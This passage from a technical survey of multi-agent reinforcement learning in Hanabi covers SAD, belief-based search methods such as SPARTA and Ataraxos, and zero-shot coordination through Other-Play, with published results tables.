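SAD learns by Q-learning. For each possible action, a neural network estimates how many more points the team can expect if the agent takes that action now and the highest-rated, or greedy, action on every later turn. During training, the agent takes a random action instead of the greedy one with probability $\epsilon$, the exploration rate.

Suppose a teammate $j$ behaves like this and has $|U|$ actions to choose from. If $u^*(\tau^j)$ is the greedy action after history $\tau^j$, the teammate's policy is

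$$\pi^j(u \mid \tau^j) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau^j) = u] + \frac{\epsilon}{|U|}.$$

Now put this policy into Bayes' rule. Let $B(\tau)$ be the observer's belief before the action, and let $p$ be the total probability that $B$ gives to records in which $u$ is the greedy action. The updated belief is

$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, u) = \lambda\, B(\tau) + (1-\lambda)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau^j) = u]\, B(\tau)}{p}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\epsilon/|U|}{\epsilon/|U| + (1-\epsilon)\,p}.$$

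The fraction weighted by $1-\lambda$ is the belief the observer would reach if the teammate never explored, and it includes only the records in which the teammate would have chosen $u$. The term weighted by $\lambda$ is the old belief. The weight $\lambda$ is the probability that the teammate drew this action at random, so the observer keeps some of the old belief whenever the action could have been random. At $\epsilon = 1$ every action is random and the observer learns nothing.

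Suppose there are 20 possible actions, as in two-player Hanabi, and the partner takes one that it would choose only on hands to which the observer had assigned a total probability of 2%.

| Exploration rate | Probability that the action was random | Updated probability of such a hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 30% |

If the initial probability is 50% instead of 2%, the updated probability at a rate of 0.1 is still above 99%. The blurring most weakens the evidence from unusual actions, which would otherwise be the most informative. If a partner uses a signal for only one hand in fifty, it is hard to tell whether they meant it or made a mistake.

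Hu and Foerster treat this exact calculation as an upper limit on what a recurrent network could infer. The Rainbow agent that Bard and colleagues tested avoided the blur from random exploration by reducing its exploration rate to zero within the first 1,000 training steps, which left it little time to explore randomly.

### Showing teammates the greedy action

SAD keeps the random actions but stops them from hiding what the agent would otherwise have done. On each turn in training, the agent picks two actions. The game executes one, which may be random. The teammates' networks receive the other, the greedy action, as an extra input on the next time step. If a partner discards a card at random when its greedy action was to hint "red", the teammate sees the discard and also learns that the partner would have hinted "red".

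With the greedy action as evidence, the update becomes

$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, u^*) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[u^*(\tau^j) = u^*]\, B(\tau)}{\sum_{\tilde\tau} \mathbb{1}[u^*(\tilde\tau^j) = u^*]\, B(\tilde\tau)},$$

and $\epsilon$ has disappeared. BAD achieves the same sharp filtering by exploring with shared rules. SAD needs no shared rule or public belief, only permission to pass extra information between agents during training. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the action that everyone sees is the greedy action. Each agent feeds it into the extra input, and nothing has to pass secretly between them.

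The network has two LSTM layers, and its hidden state has to store whatever the network infers from the partner's choices. Hu and Foerster replaced the record of past hints in the input with BAD's V0 belief, the probabilities that follow from card counts and hints. They gave the baselines the same input, so all their agents have an explicit grounded belief and differ from BAD in how they learn conventions.

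One baseline, independent Q-learning, has each player estimate the team's future reward from its own action and treat the others as part of the environment. Another, value decomposition, represents the value of the team's joint action as a sum of one contribution per player and trains that sum. SAD adds the greedy-action input to the value-decomposition agent.

### Predicting one's own cards

A network trained only on the score may learn a crude representation of its own hand. To counter this, Hu and Foerster also tested SAD with an auxiliary task in which the network predicts, during training, whether each card in its hand is playable, discardable or of unknown status. The training algorithm adds the prediction error to the Q-learning error, which pushes the hidden state to carry this information. The agent does not use the predictions to choose its moves. These predictions are much coarser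 than BAD's belief, with three labels instead of 25 kinds of card.

### Results in the two games

In the small game with two cards and three actions, the greedy-action input raised Q-learning's average score over 100 runs from about 9.5 to 9.97 out of 10, so nearly every run must have found the best convention.

For Hanabi, Hu and Foerster trained each method 13 times and tested each agent on 100,000 games. They report the average over the runs, and also the best run because earlier results, including BAD's, came from the best agent in a population. The two-player scores below use the strict count.

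| Agent | Average of 13 runs | Perfect games, average | Best run | Perfect games, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.77 | 43.9% | 23.97 | 50.5% |
| Value decomposition | 23.83 | 45.0% | 23.96 | 50.3% |
| SAD | 23.87 | 47.9% | 24.01 | 52.4% |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.02 | 54.4% | 24.08 | 56.1% |
| BAD | – | – | 23.92 | 58.6% |

The greedy-action input raises value decomposition's average score by only 0.04 points, which could be luck, since the standard error of each average is 0.03. Card prediction adds another 0.15 points and raises the share of perfect games by 6.5 percentage points, which is clearly more than luck. One likely reason the greedy action helped so little is that exploration caused little blur to remove. The highest exploration rate in these runs was 0.1, and most of the 80 parallel processes that generated games used far lower rates.

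With more players the pattern changes. These are averages over 13 runs:

| Agent | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.02 | 21.99 | 20.60 |
| Value decomposition | 23.71 | 23.03 | 21.18 |
| SAD | 23.69 | 23.27 | 22.06 |
| SAD with card prediction | 23.56 | 22.78 | 21.47 |

The greedy-action input makes no difference with three players but adds almost a point with five. Card prediction now lowers the score, by about half a point with four and five players. Hu and Foerster write that it drastically hurts performance with three to five players and leave the reason open, but the three-player difference is small enough to be luck. With five players, card prediction made the runs more alike, and they were sometimes ahead during training but finished lower. The agents with three or more players were all still improving after 72 hours, so some of these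 gaps may reflect how fast a method learns rather than how well it can play.

All of these agents score well below what is possible in larger teams. WTFWThat, a hand-coded program that encodes information for several players in each hint, averages 24.20, 24.83 and 24.89 points with three, four and five players in tests by Bard and colleagues. Hu and Foerster suggest that SAD may fall short because it does not deliberately explore different conventions. SAD's greedy-action input makes a convention easier to read but does not help the team look for a better one.

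### What the comparison with BAD supports

Under the strict count, the best runs of the two plain baselines scored 23.97 and 23.96, beating BAD's 23.92. The baselines have no greedy-action input, no card prediction and no calculation of what a partner's action implies. They also trained on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics cards, whereas Bard and colleagues estimated that training a population of 30 ACHA agents took about 100 processor-years, probably an overestimate.

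BAD had trained under the lenient count, however, and had not learned to protect its last life. Hu and Foerster point out that this may explain why BAD has the highest share of perfect games in the table but a lower average. BAD loses 0.257 points when its games are rescored. If its failed games had reached about 20 points, that is roughly one failure in 80 games. On the same assumption, one fewer failure per 400 games would close its gap to the baselines, so a little more caution could reverse the ranking.

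The results undermine the conclusion Foerster and colleagues drew from their own comparison, that explicit beliefs outperform the implicit beliefs of recurrent networks, but they don't show that recurrent networks are better than BAD. The LSTM agents in that comparison learned by a different method, and a recurrent network with better training reaches about the same score as BAD. An explicit belief may still help a given network, but settling that would require comparing a Q-learning agent with and without BAD's belief, or training a version of BAD under the strict count.

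Later work has further weakened the case for explicit inference in self-play. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes successful actions more likely and limits how much the policy can change in each update. Their agents were not given their teammates' greedy actions or trained to predict cards. They tested two versions, both of which train a second network to estimate how well the game is going. In one, each agent learns only from its own observations. In the other, called MAPPO, the second network also receives the player's own cards. In two-player Hanabi, the first version averaged 24.00 and MAPPO averaged 23.89, with a best run of 24.23. SAD without card prediction averaged 23.87.

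Yu and colleagues chose a feed-forward policy network for MAPPO with two players, so the policy had no hidden state to carry a belief from turn to turn. The environment's record of past hints partly served that purpose. With five players, MAPPO averaged 23.04, while the version whose second network doesn't see the player's own cards averaged only 20.75. Access to hidden cards during training thus made a large difference, even though no agent computed a belief about them.

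Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, averaged 24 points over ten runs with a simplified form of Q-learning and value decomposition. Their method doesn't store past games for reuse, which saved about 250 gigabytes of memory in Hanabi and made training four times as fast as a recurrent Q-learning program. Its exploration rate starts at 1, where an action reveals nothing about the partner's hand, and falls during training. The agents evidently still developed good conventions later.

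So a network can do without an explicit model of its partner when the two players train together for billions of steps. It may still need one if it has much less experience or plays with an unfamiliar partner. SAD agents from separate training runs play very badly together.

### Computed hand probabilities with little training

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) tested explicit beliefs by giving the Rainbow agent computed probabilities in place of its usual record of hints. They trained it within the limit of 100 million steps that Bard and colleagues had proposed for comparing efficient learners. They presented the work at a workshop in 2019 and posted it in 2021.

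A level-0 belief gives the probability of each hand the agent might hold, based on the hints and the cards it can see. The exact formula treats the hand as cards drawn without replacement, but to save time the agent treats the cards as independent. Suppose it knows that two of its cards are red, and the unseen red cards are two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The exact probability that they are a 3 and then a 4 is $2/5 \times 2/4 = 0.20$. The approximation gives $2/5 \times 2/5 = 0.16$, and assigns probability 0.04 to a pair of red 5s, which is impossible.

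A level-1 belief is the agent's estimate of what its partner believes about the partner's own hand. The partner's probabilities depend on the cards it can see, including the agent's hand, which the agent cannot see. The agent could sample many possible hands for itself and average the results, but this was slow, and small samples gave poor scores. Fuchs and colleagues therefore had the agent assume it holds its most likely hand, count the partner's cards as unseen, and recalculate the probabilities from the partner's point of view.

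These beliefs are nested but remain grounded. The calculation does not take into account why the partner chose one hint over another, so it leaves out the inference that BAD performs.

The agent also earns a bonus for making its partner better informed:

$$r = \max_{j \neq i} \sum_k \Big[ W\big(c^j_k, b_t\big) - W\big(c^j_k, b_{t+1}\big) \Big].$$

Here $c^j_k$ is the true identity of teammate $j$'s card $k$, and $b_t$ is the agent's estimate at step $t$ of what $j$ believes about it. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The bonus is positive if the estimated belief has moved closer to the truth. Tian and colleagues had used a similar reward, but they trained their belief network on the players' true private information, while this agent needs only the hand it can see and its own estimate. A weight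 $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus relative to the game's score.

Fuchs and colleagues compared their agents with the Rainbow scores that Bard and colleagues had published. These are average scores:

| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 |
| Level-0 belief | 21.55 | 19.78 | 17.40 | 18.87 |
| Level-1 belief | 21.43 | 19.76 | 19.13 | 18.49 |

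The new agents gained about a point with two and three players and more than three points with five. Reasoning about the partner's belief clearly beat the simpler version only with four players. Nested beliefs improved on Rainbow only when Fuchs and colleagues added the bonus. They tried bonus weights of 0, 2, 7 and 25 and got the best results with 2. Above about 10, scores fell sharply. They suspect that agents with a very large bonus spend all their hint tokens describing each other's hands and neglect the piles.

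This supports the idea that useful signals are hard to discover from the score alone, since a bonus for informing others helped more than keeping better track of information. However, the experiment stopped at 100 million steps, a hundredth of the experience that Yu and colleagues gave their agents, so the bonus may only speed up the discovery of signals that longer training would find anyway.

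## 2019 to 2025: search with beliefs during play

SAD and the networks that followed it choose a move in one pass, without comparing it with the alternatives. Programs for chess, Go and poker gain much of their strength from search, simulating the consequences of several moves before choosing one. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) brought search to Hanabi with a method called SPARTA. To simulate a game of Hanabi, a player has to fill in the cards it cannot see, so search needs an explicit belief about those cards even if the policy it improves has none.

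### One player searches

The players first agree on a base policy, which Lerer and colleagues call the blueprint. It can be a hand-coded program or a trained network, as long as it always chooses the same move after the same history. In single-agent search, one player searches and the others follow the base policy for the whole game.

In SPARTA, the searching player keeps a list of all the hands it might hold, with a probability for each. When the partner moves, the player deletes every hand for which the base policy would have made a different move. SPARTA computes this update exactly, using about two million evaluations of the base policy per game, while BAD approximates it by sampling.

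On its own turn, the player draws hands from the list, tries each legal move with them, and simulates the rest of the game with everyone following the base policy. It departs from the base policy only if another move's average final score is more than 0.05 points higher.

In this invented example, three hands remain on the list, and they differ only in the newest card. That card is a red 3 that is ready to play, a green 5 that the team must keep, or a useless blue 2. The partner has just given a hint about a different card. The base policy recommends giving a hint, and the player must choose between that and playing the newest card.

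| Newest card | Probability before the partner's hint | Would the base policy have given that hint? | Probability after | Average score after playing the card | Average score after hinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 0.5 | yes | 0.71 | 24 | 23 |
| Green 5 | 0.2 | yes | 0.29 | 22 | 24 |
| Blue 2 | 0.3 | no | 0 | 22 | 24 |

With the updated probabilities, playing the card averages 23.43 and hinting averages 23.29. The gain of 0.14 exceeds the threshold, so the player plays the card. With the original probabilities, before the blue 2 was deleted, playing would have averaged 23.0 and hinting 23.5, so the player would have given the hint.

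The simulations also include the partner's reaction. If an unexpected move would mislead the partner, the simulated partner makes the same mistake and that move's average falls.

To save time, the program drops a move from the comparison once it has simulated it at least 100 times and its average is clearly below the best. Together with the 0.05 threshold, this cuts the number of simulations about tenfold. The threshold also raised the score of SmartBot, the hand-coded player, when the program ran many simulations. Lerer and colleagues suggest this may be because SmartBot's own moves leave more for later searches to improve.

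### What the guarantee covers

Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot make the team worse on average, apart from an error due to the limited number of simulations:

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{base}} \;\geq\; -\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $V$ is the expected score, $T$ the maximum number of turns, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulations per move.

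The proof adds search one turn at a time. If the team searches only on the first turn and then follows the base policy, search can choose a worse move than the base policy's only because of sampling error, since the base policy's move is among the candidates. The expected loss is at most $2\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$. Searching on each further turn adds at most the same loss, so the total over $T$ turns is at most $2T\Delta|A|/\sqrt{N}$.

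The bound is very loose. In a 60-turn game with a maximum score of 25, it allows a loss of 600 points when there are 20 actions and 10,000 simulations per move. It is still useful because it shows that sampling error is the only possible source of loss, and that more simulations remove it. This holds only if the searching player's belief is exact, which requires everyone to play the agreed policy or search by an agreed procedure. The theorem also compares the result only with the base policy, so a team that starts with poor conventions may keep most of them.

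### Every player searches

If a second player starts searching, its moves no longer follow the base policy, and the first player's list of possible hands becomes wrong. Lerer and colleagues tested this with two SmartBot players who each searched as if the other did not. A player's list could become empty, because no hand was consistent with the partner's moves under the base policy. Lerer and colleagues therefore had each player allow for a small probability that the partner had departed from the base policy.

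SmartBot averaged 22.99 points without search and 24.21 when one player searched. When both players searched independently and departed from the base policy for any estimated gain, the average fell to about 14. Requiring an estimated gain of at least 0.2 points raised it to 24.18 at best, no better than with one player searching.

Multi-agent search avoids the problem by having every player reproduce the others' searches using the same random seed. The acting player's choice depends on the cards it sees, which its partner doesn't know, so both players have to repeat the search for every set of cards the acting player might be seeing. In two-player Hanabi, this can take nearly ten million searches for one move.

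The players keep this calculation manageable by agreeing on a limit, such as 10,000 possibilities. If more remain, they postpone the calculation, because later hints and plays usually rule many of them out. For example, a hint might reduce ten million possibilities to 100,000. Until the players have finished the postponed calculation, only the one who searched last may search again, and the others follow the base policy.

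With SmartBot and a limit of 10,000, the players searched on 86% of turns instead of 50%, and the average score rose from 24.21 to 24.48. Simulations per game rose from about 150,000 to 180 million, and computing time per game rose from two core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) to about 90.

### What search added to the network

For the main results, Lerer and colleagues used the best SAD agent for each number of players as the base policy. The table gives average scores, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

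| Players | SAD alone | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |
| 3 | 23.99 (50.4%) | 24.61 (74.5%) | – |
| 4 | 23.81 (41.5%) | 24.49 (64.2%) | – |
| 5 | 23.01 (13.9%) | 23.91 (32.9%) | – |

Search by one player closes 45% to 61% of the gap between SAD's score and a perfect 25. Lerer and colleagues ran multi-agent search only with two players, because in larger groups each player sees more cards and the number of possibilities grows. There are no reliable statistics for the best human players, but experienced players told them that a strong pair might get a perfect score in 60% to 70% of games.

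Search even helped the hand-coded WTFWThat, whose four-player average rose from 24.83 to 24.96.

The searching player both infers its hand explicitly and looks ahead. SPARTA cannot look ahead without the inference, so the scores do not show how much each contributes to these gains. To test whether a network could learn the benefit of search, Lerer and colleagues trained one on 1.3 million games to imitate SmartBot with one searcher. The network averaged 23.32 without search, keeping about a quarter of the gain, and 24.37 when one player searched on top of it.

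### Sampling hands from a network

SPARTA has to store every possible hand and the network's memory state for each. This is feasible in standard Hanabi but quickly becomes impractical with larger hands. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a network that generates likely hands.

They trained this belief network on games between copies of the base policy, in which the true hands are available as the correct answers. It reads the player's history and predicts the hand one card at a time, from the oldest to the newest, taking the cards it has already predicted into account:

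$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid \tau^i) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(c_k \mid c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}, \tau^i).$$

This belief, unlike BAD's, captures how the cards in a hand depend on one another. The program discards any sampled hand that contradicts the hints or the visible cards.

Learned Belief Search also saves time by stopping each simulation after a fixed number of moves and using the base policy's estimate of the remaining score. It also keeps private cards out of the recurrent part of the policy network, so the program can switch to a different sampled hand without replaying the game from the start.

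Hu and colleagues compared the two methods in two-player games with one searcher, using five processor cores and one graphics card. They also enlarged the hands to six and seven cards, and limited the seven-card game to four hint tokens to keep it difficult. The times are per game, and the simulations in Learned Belief Search stop after 16 moves.

| Cards per hand | Base policy | SPARTA | Learned Belief Search |
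|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.08 | 24.52 (215 seconds) | 24.48 (47 seconds) |
| 6 | 24.57 | 24.82 (1,747 seconds) | 24.76 (42 seconds) |
| 7 | 23.67 | out of memory | 24.26 (58 seconds) |

In the standard game, search with sampled beliefs kept 91% of SPARTA's gain and ran 4.6 times as fast. With six cards, it kept 76% and took about a fortieth of the time. When the simulations stopped after one move, it still kept 55% on average and took six seconds per game.

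Search helps weak policies most. A base policy trained for one hour averaged 15.38, and Learned Belief Search raised its average to 19.27. A larger network trained for 72 hours averaged 24.42 without search, close to the 24.52 that SPARTA reached with the smaller network. SPARTA raised the larger network's average to 24.66, and Learned Belief Search raised it to 24.62. A better network therefore replaces some of the gain from search, but not all of it.

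Hu and colleagues also found that the learned belief is less reliable in positions that the belief network has seldom seen in training. Search leads to such positions when it finds good moves that the base policy rarely tries. When simulations ran to the end of the game, the network failed to produce enough legal hands in 0.1% of games, compared with 0.0083% for shorter simulations. The average score was also slightly lower with the longer simulations, at 24.42. When both players searched, the average fell from 24.48 to 24.34 because each player's belief network had learned from partners who never search.

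### Retraining the belief at each turn

SPARTA's simulations keep everyone on the base policy after the current move, so it cannot find a move that helps only if the partner also responds differently. Searching for both players at once could find such moves. Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* that an exhaustive search over two moves would have to consider about $20^{20}$ joint plans. They instead continue training the policy network during the game, on positions drawn from the public belief, and all players adopt the retrained policy if it does better. This takes about 180 seconds per move, compared with four seconds for single-agent SPARTA.

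The method needs a public belief that accounts for policies chosen moments earlier. In principle a belief network could take the new policy as an input, but no one had made this work when Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*, proposed retraining the belief network during play as well. Their starting point is the Bayesian update from one turn to the next:

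$$b_t(x) \propto P(o_t \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x', \pi_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(x').$$

Here $x$ stands for the full situation, including everyone's cards and histories, $b_t$ is the public belief, $o_t$ is what everyone sees at step $t$, and $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy the players just used. When there are too many situations to compute the sum, the program can draw situations from the previous belief, play one step of each with the policy now in use, and record what everyone would see. It then trains the belief network on these examples. The network doesn't need the policy as an input because the examples already reflect it.

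Sokota and colleagues compared this procedure, called belief fine-tuning, with exact beliefs and with a belief network that stayed fixed after initial training. The table gives two-player averages when both players use Fickinger and colleagues' search method.

| Variant | Base policy | Exact belief | Fixed belief network | Fine-tuned belief network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.23 | 24.62 | 24.35 | 24.58 |
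| Two hint tokens | 22.99 | 23.76 | 23.35 | 23.69 |
| Seven cards, four hint tokens | 23.67 | infeasible | 23.71 | 24.18 |

Fine-tuning kept about 90% of the exact belief's gain in the first two variants, while the fixed network kept 31% and 47%. These shares are approximate because the standard errors are 0.02 to 0.04 points. Simulations based on the fixed network also greatly overestimated the gains from search, so the program kept adopting changes that did little. Most of the benefit of search here depends on the quality of the explicit belief.

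The method trains the belief network for 10,000 steps at every decision, in addition to retraining the policy. This extra computation helped little in the seven-card game, where one searcher with a fine-tuned belief also averaged 24.18. Learned Belief Search, which needs much less computation, had reached 24.26 with one searcher, starting from a base policy with the same average. Searching jointly helped most when hint tokens were scarce. With exact beliefs and two tokens, Fickinger and colleagues' method averaged 23.76 and multi-agent SPARTA averaged 23.67.

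### Public beliefs in poker

Poker programs had already searched from public beliefs. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) credits search combined with learned value functions for programs that outplay people at poker. DeepStack (2017) and ReBeL (2020) train a network to estimate the value of a public belief, so a search can stop before the end of a hand. Their approach depends on Texas hold'em having only 1,326 possible private hands and on the two players having opposed interests. No opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy in such a game, so the program's belief about the opponent's hand need not match how that opponent really plays. In a cooperative game, a player's belief does have to match the partner's real policy. An equilibrium can also be a poor result for a team. In BAD's two-card test game, for example, both players can settle on always choosing B, and neither can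 do better by changing alone.

### One method for four games

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, dropped the public belief and went back to sampling from a learned private belief. Their program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, with more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. They used the same design for Hanabi, Barrage (a smaller version of Stratego), and dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third.

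Ataraxos trains a policy network by self-play, then freezes it and trains a belief network on the policy's games to predict the true hidden information. In Stratego the belief network predicts the opponent's pieces one after another, and in Hanabi it has the same structure as in Learned Belief Search. During play, the program samples hidden information, simulates each possible move and averages the results for each move, as SPARTA does.

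The main difference is in how it uses those averages. SPARTA plays the best move, while Ataraxos makes a limited adjustment to the network's probabilities. In Stratego the new probability of a move $a$ is

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \propto \left[\, e^{\hat q(a)}\, \rho(a)^{\alpha}\, \pi_\theta(a)^{\beta} \,\right]^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Here $\hat q(a)$ is the move's average value on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, $\pi_\theta$ is the trained policy and $\rho$ is a policy that chooses almost at random. With the published settings of $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$, an extra 0.02 in estimated value makes a move about 2.5 times as likely relative to the others. The formula has the same form as a training update, applied to a single decision.

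Without the term that keeps search close to the trained policy, Ataraxos's Stratego rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 of the network without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to search exploiting quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

They also tested how much the learned belief contributes by replacing it with one that assumes the opponent arranges and moves pieces at random. The rating was then 2,148. More than half of the gain from search therefore seems to depend on inferences from the opponent's choices, although the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap slightly. No similar comparison exists for Ataraxos in Hanabi.

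Each row of the Hanabi results comes from 10,000 games. Each policy network trained for two days and each belief network for one day, on a single graphics card.

| Players | No search | All players search | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, all search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.654 | 69.6% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 24.612 | 24.863 | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.852 | 68.5% | 88.4% |
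| 5 | 23.485 | 24.410 | 26.8% | 58.1% |

The score rose with each additional searcher, even though the players didn't reproduce one another's searches as SPARTA's players do. With five players, one searcher raised the average to 24.008, and having the other four search as well added 0.4 points. In Learned Belief Search, a second searcher lowered the score. A likely reason for the difference is that the limited adjustment keeps each player close to the policy that the partners' belief networks learned from.

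Sokota and colleagues describe these as the best results so far for every number of players. The two-player average matches the 24.66 that SPARTA reached in 2021 on the larger network, though Ataraxos needed much less computation than Fickinger and colleagues' method. WTFWThat still scores higher with four and five players, at 24.96 and 24.94 with one searcher.

Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Training cost less than $8,000. In Barrage, the network without search beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21 with three draws, and the version with search won a second series by 31 to 14 with five draws.

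In dou dizhu, search improved on the network alone by 0.107 points per deal. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search especially helps the two cooperating players coordinate. Against the network without search, the cooperating pair gained 0.120 points from search and the single player gained 0.095, but the standard errors of 0.035 are too large to show that the pair benefits more.

### When the partner plays differently

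In Hanabi, all of these methods assume that the searching player knows the partner's policy. Lerer and colleagues consider this reasonable for self-driving cars from one company or robots working together in a factory, and leave partners with unfamiliar policies to later work.

In Stratego, a mismatch between the assumed and actual opponents did little visible harm. Ataraxos's belief network learned only from the program's own games, but it still helped against human opponents. The simulations estimate how good a move would be if both sides played like Ataraxos. As in poker, the players' interests are opposed, which protects a strategy that is strong by that measure against opponents who play differently.

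A cooperating player has no such protection. Suppose that in the three-hand example the partner gives that hint only when the newest card is the blue 2. The searching player has then deleted the true hand from its list, so it plays a useless card and loses a life. More simulations would only give it a more precise estimate of the wrong average. A small mismatch between the partner's assumed and actual policies is enough to cause this kind of failure. The two SmartBot players that searched independently shared a base policy and departed from it only where search suggested something better, yet without a threshold their average score fell by almost nine points.

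Agents from separate training runs disagree far more. In *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022), Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues tested 13 SAD agents that averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves but 6.26 with one another. An exact belief computed for one of these agents would be wrong for most of the others, so Muglich and colleagues searched with a belief network trained on several partners.

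With human partners, the base policy can at least be learned from records of human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a version of SPARTA that starts from a policy trained to imitate people and penalises moves that depart from it. This version predicted human moves as well as the imitation policy or slightly better, and scored much higher in self-play. It still assumes that every human partner follows the same average policy, so it can misinterpret the moves of a person with unusual conventions.

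## 2020 to 2022: training for partners never met

Muglich and colleagues tested 13 SAD agents that had all learned by the same method and were about equally strong. Their average score was 23.97 when they played with copies of themselves, but 6.26 when they played with one another. Hu and colleagues had reported a steeper fall in the Other-Play paper of 2020. Their 12 SAD agents, which used four slightly different network designs among them, averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

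The agents failed together because each had learned a code that worked with its own copy. One SAD agent, for example, named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

The three-action game from the first section has the same problem in a single move. Two agents earn 2 if they both pick the first action or both pick the second, lose 2 if one picks the first and the other picks the second, and earn 1 if either picks the third. Self-play never settles on the safe third action, because agreeing on one of the other two earns more. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers tried three ways to train agents to make the safe choice. Other-Play changes the agent's training partner, Off-Belief Learning changes how the agent interprets its partner, and k-level reasoning trains a chain of agents that each adapt to the one before.

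### Other-Play

Other-Play keeps self-play but disguises the partner. It maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\, J_{SP}(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \,\big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a way of renaming the states, actions and observations that leaves the game itself unchanged, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after the renaming. The three-action game has two symmetries, since one can leave the actions alone or swap the first two. An agent that always picks the first action therefore meets a partner that does the same in half of its games and a partner that always picks the second in the other half, and averages 0. Always picking the third action earns 1 under both symmetries, so it wins.

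In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible renamings. For each training game, every agent gets its own random renaming, applied to both what it sees and what it does, so one agent's red may be the other's blue. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" fails, because the partner may see the hint as "blue". Ranks are not interchangeable, and Other-Play agents usually learn to name a card's rank when they want the partner to play it.

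Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, with and without the auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether its own cards are playable. They trained 12 agents of each kind.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
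| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play barely lowers self-play scores, so the colour codes it removes were not necessary for a high score. Card prediction on its own raised cross-play scores by more than Other-Play did, although it does not address symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on grounded information and confident predictions. Better beliefs about its own cards may therefore make an agent easier to play with. The gains from Other-Play also depended on the network. Agents with the smallest networks cooperated almost perfectly across runs, while those with larger networks found more varied strategies and did worse. The 12 Other-Play agents that Muglich and colleagues trained averaged 16.88 in cross-play.

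### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a SAD agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. To reduce the effect of luck in the deal, two people played each deck, one with each agent.

| | With the Other-Play agent | With the self-play agent |
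|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games that ended with the loss of the third life | 45% | 85% |

The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three, a result that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.004). Teams kept their points after losing the third life. Under the published rules, the averages could have been at most 13.75 and 3.75, even if every surviving team had scored 25.

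The self-play agent was a fairly strong baseline. Hu and colleagues had picked it for its cross-play score, and it averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It still played badly with people, so agreement between training runs doesn't guarantee agreement with humans. The trial also compared only one agent of each kind, so part of the difference may come from those two agents rather than their training methods.

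### Conventions that survive the renaming

Other-Play removes only conventions that break a symmetry. The worst partner among the agents trained with SAD and Other-Play used a hint of any colour to tell the other player to play its fifth card. This convention is as arbitrary as "red means play your newest card", but it treats all colours alike, so renaming the colours does not change it.

The Other-Play objective can also have several optimal solutions that do badly when paired with each other. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game in which two players each pull one of two levers, twice. Each round, they earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. Nothing distinguishes the levers at first, so the players can only choose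 at random. If they match, they can match again in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Either rule earns 0.5 on average, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But a player who repeats and a player who switches lose 0.5 on average when paired, because after matching in the first round they always pull different levers in the second.

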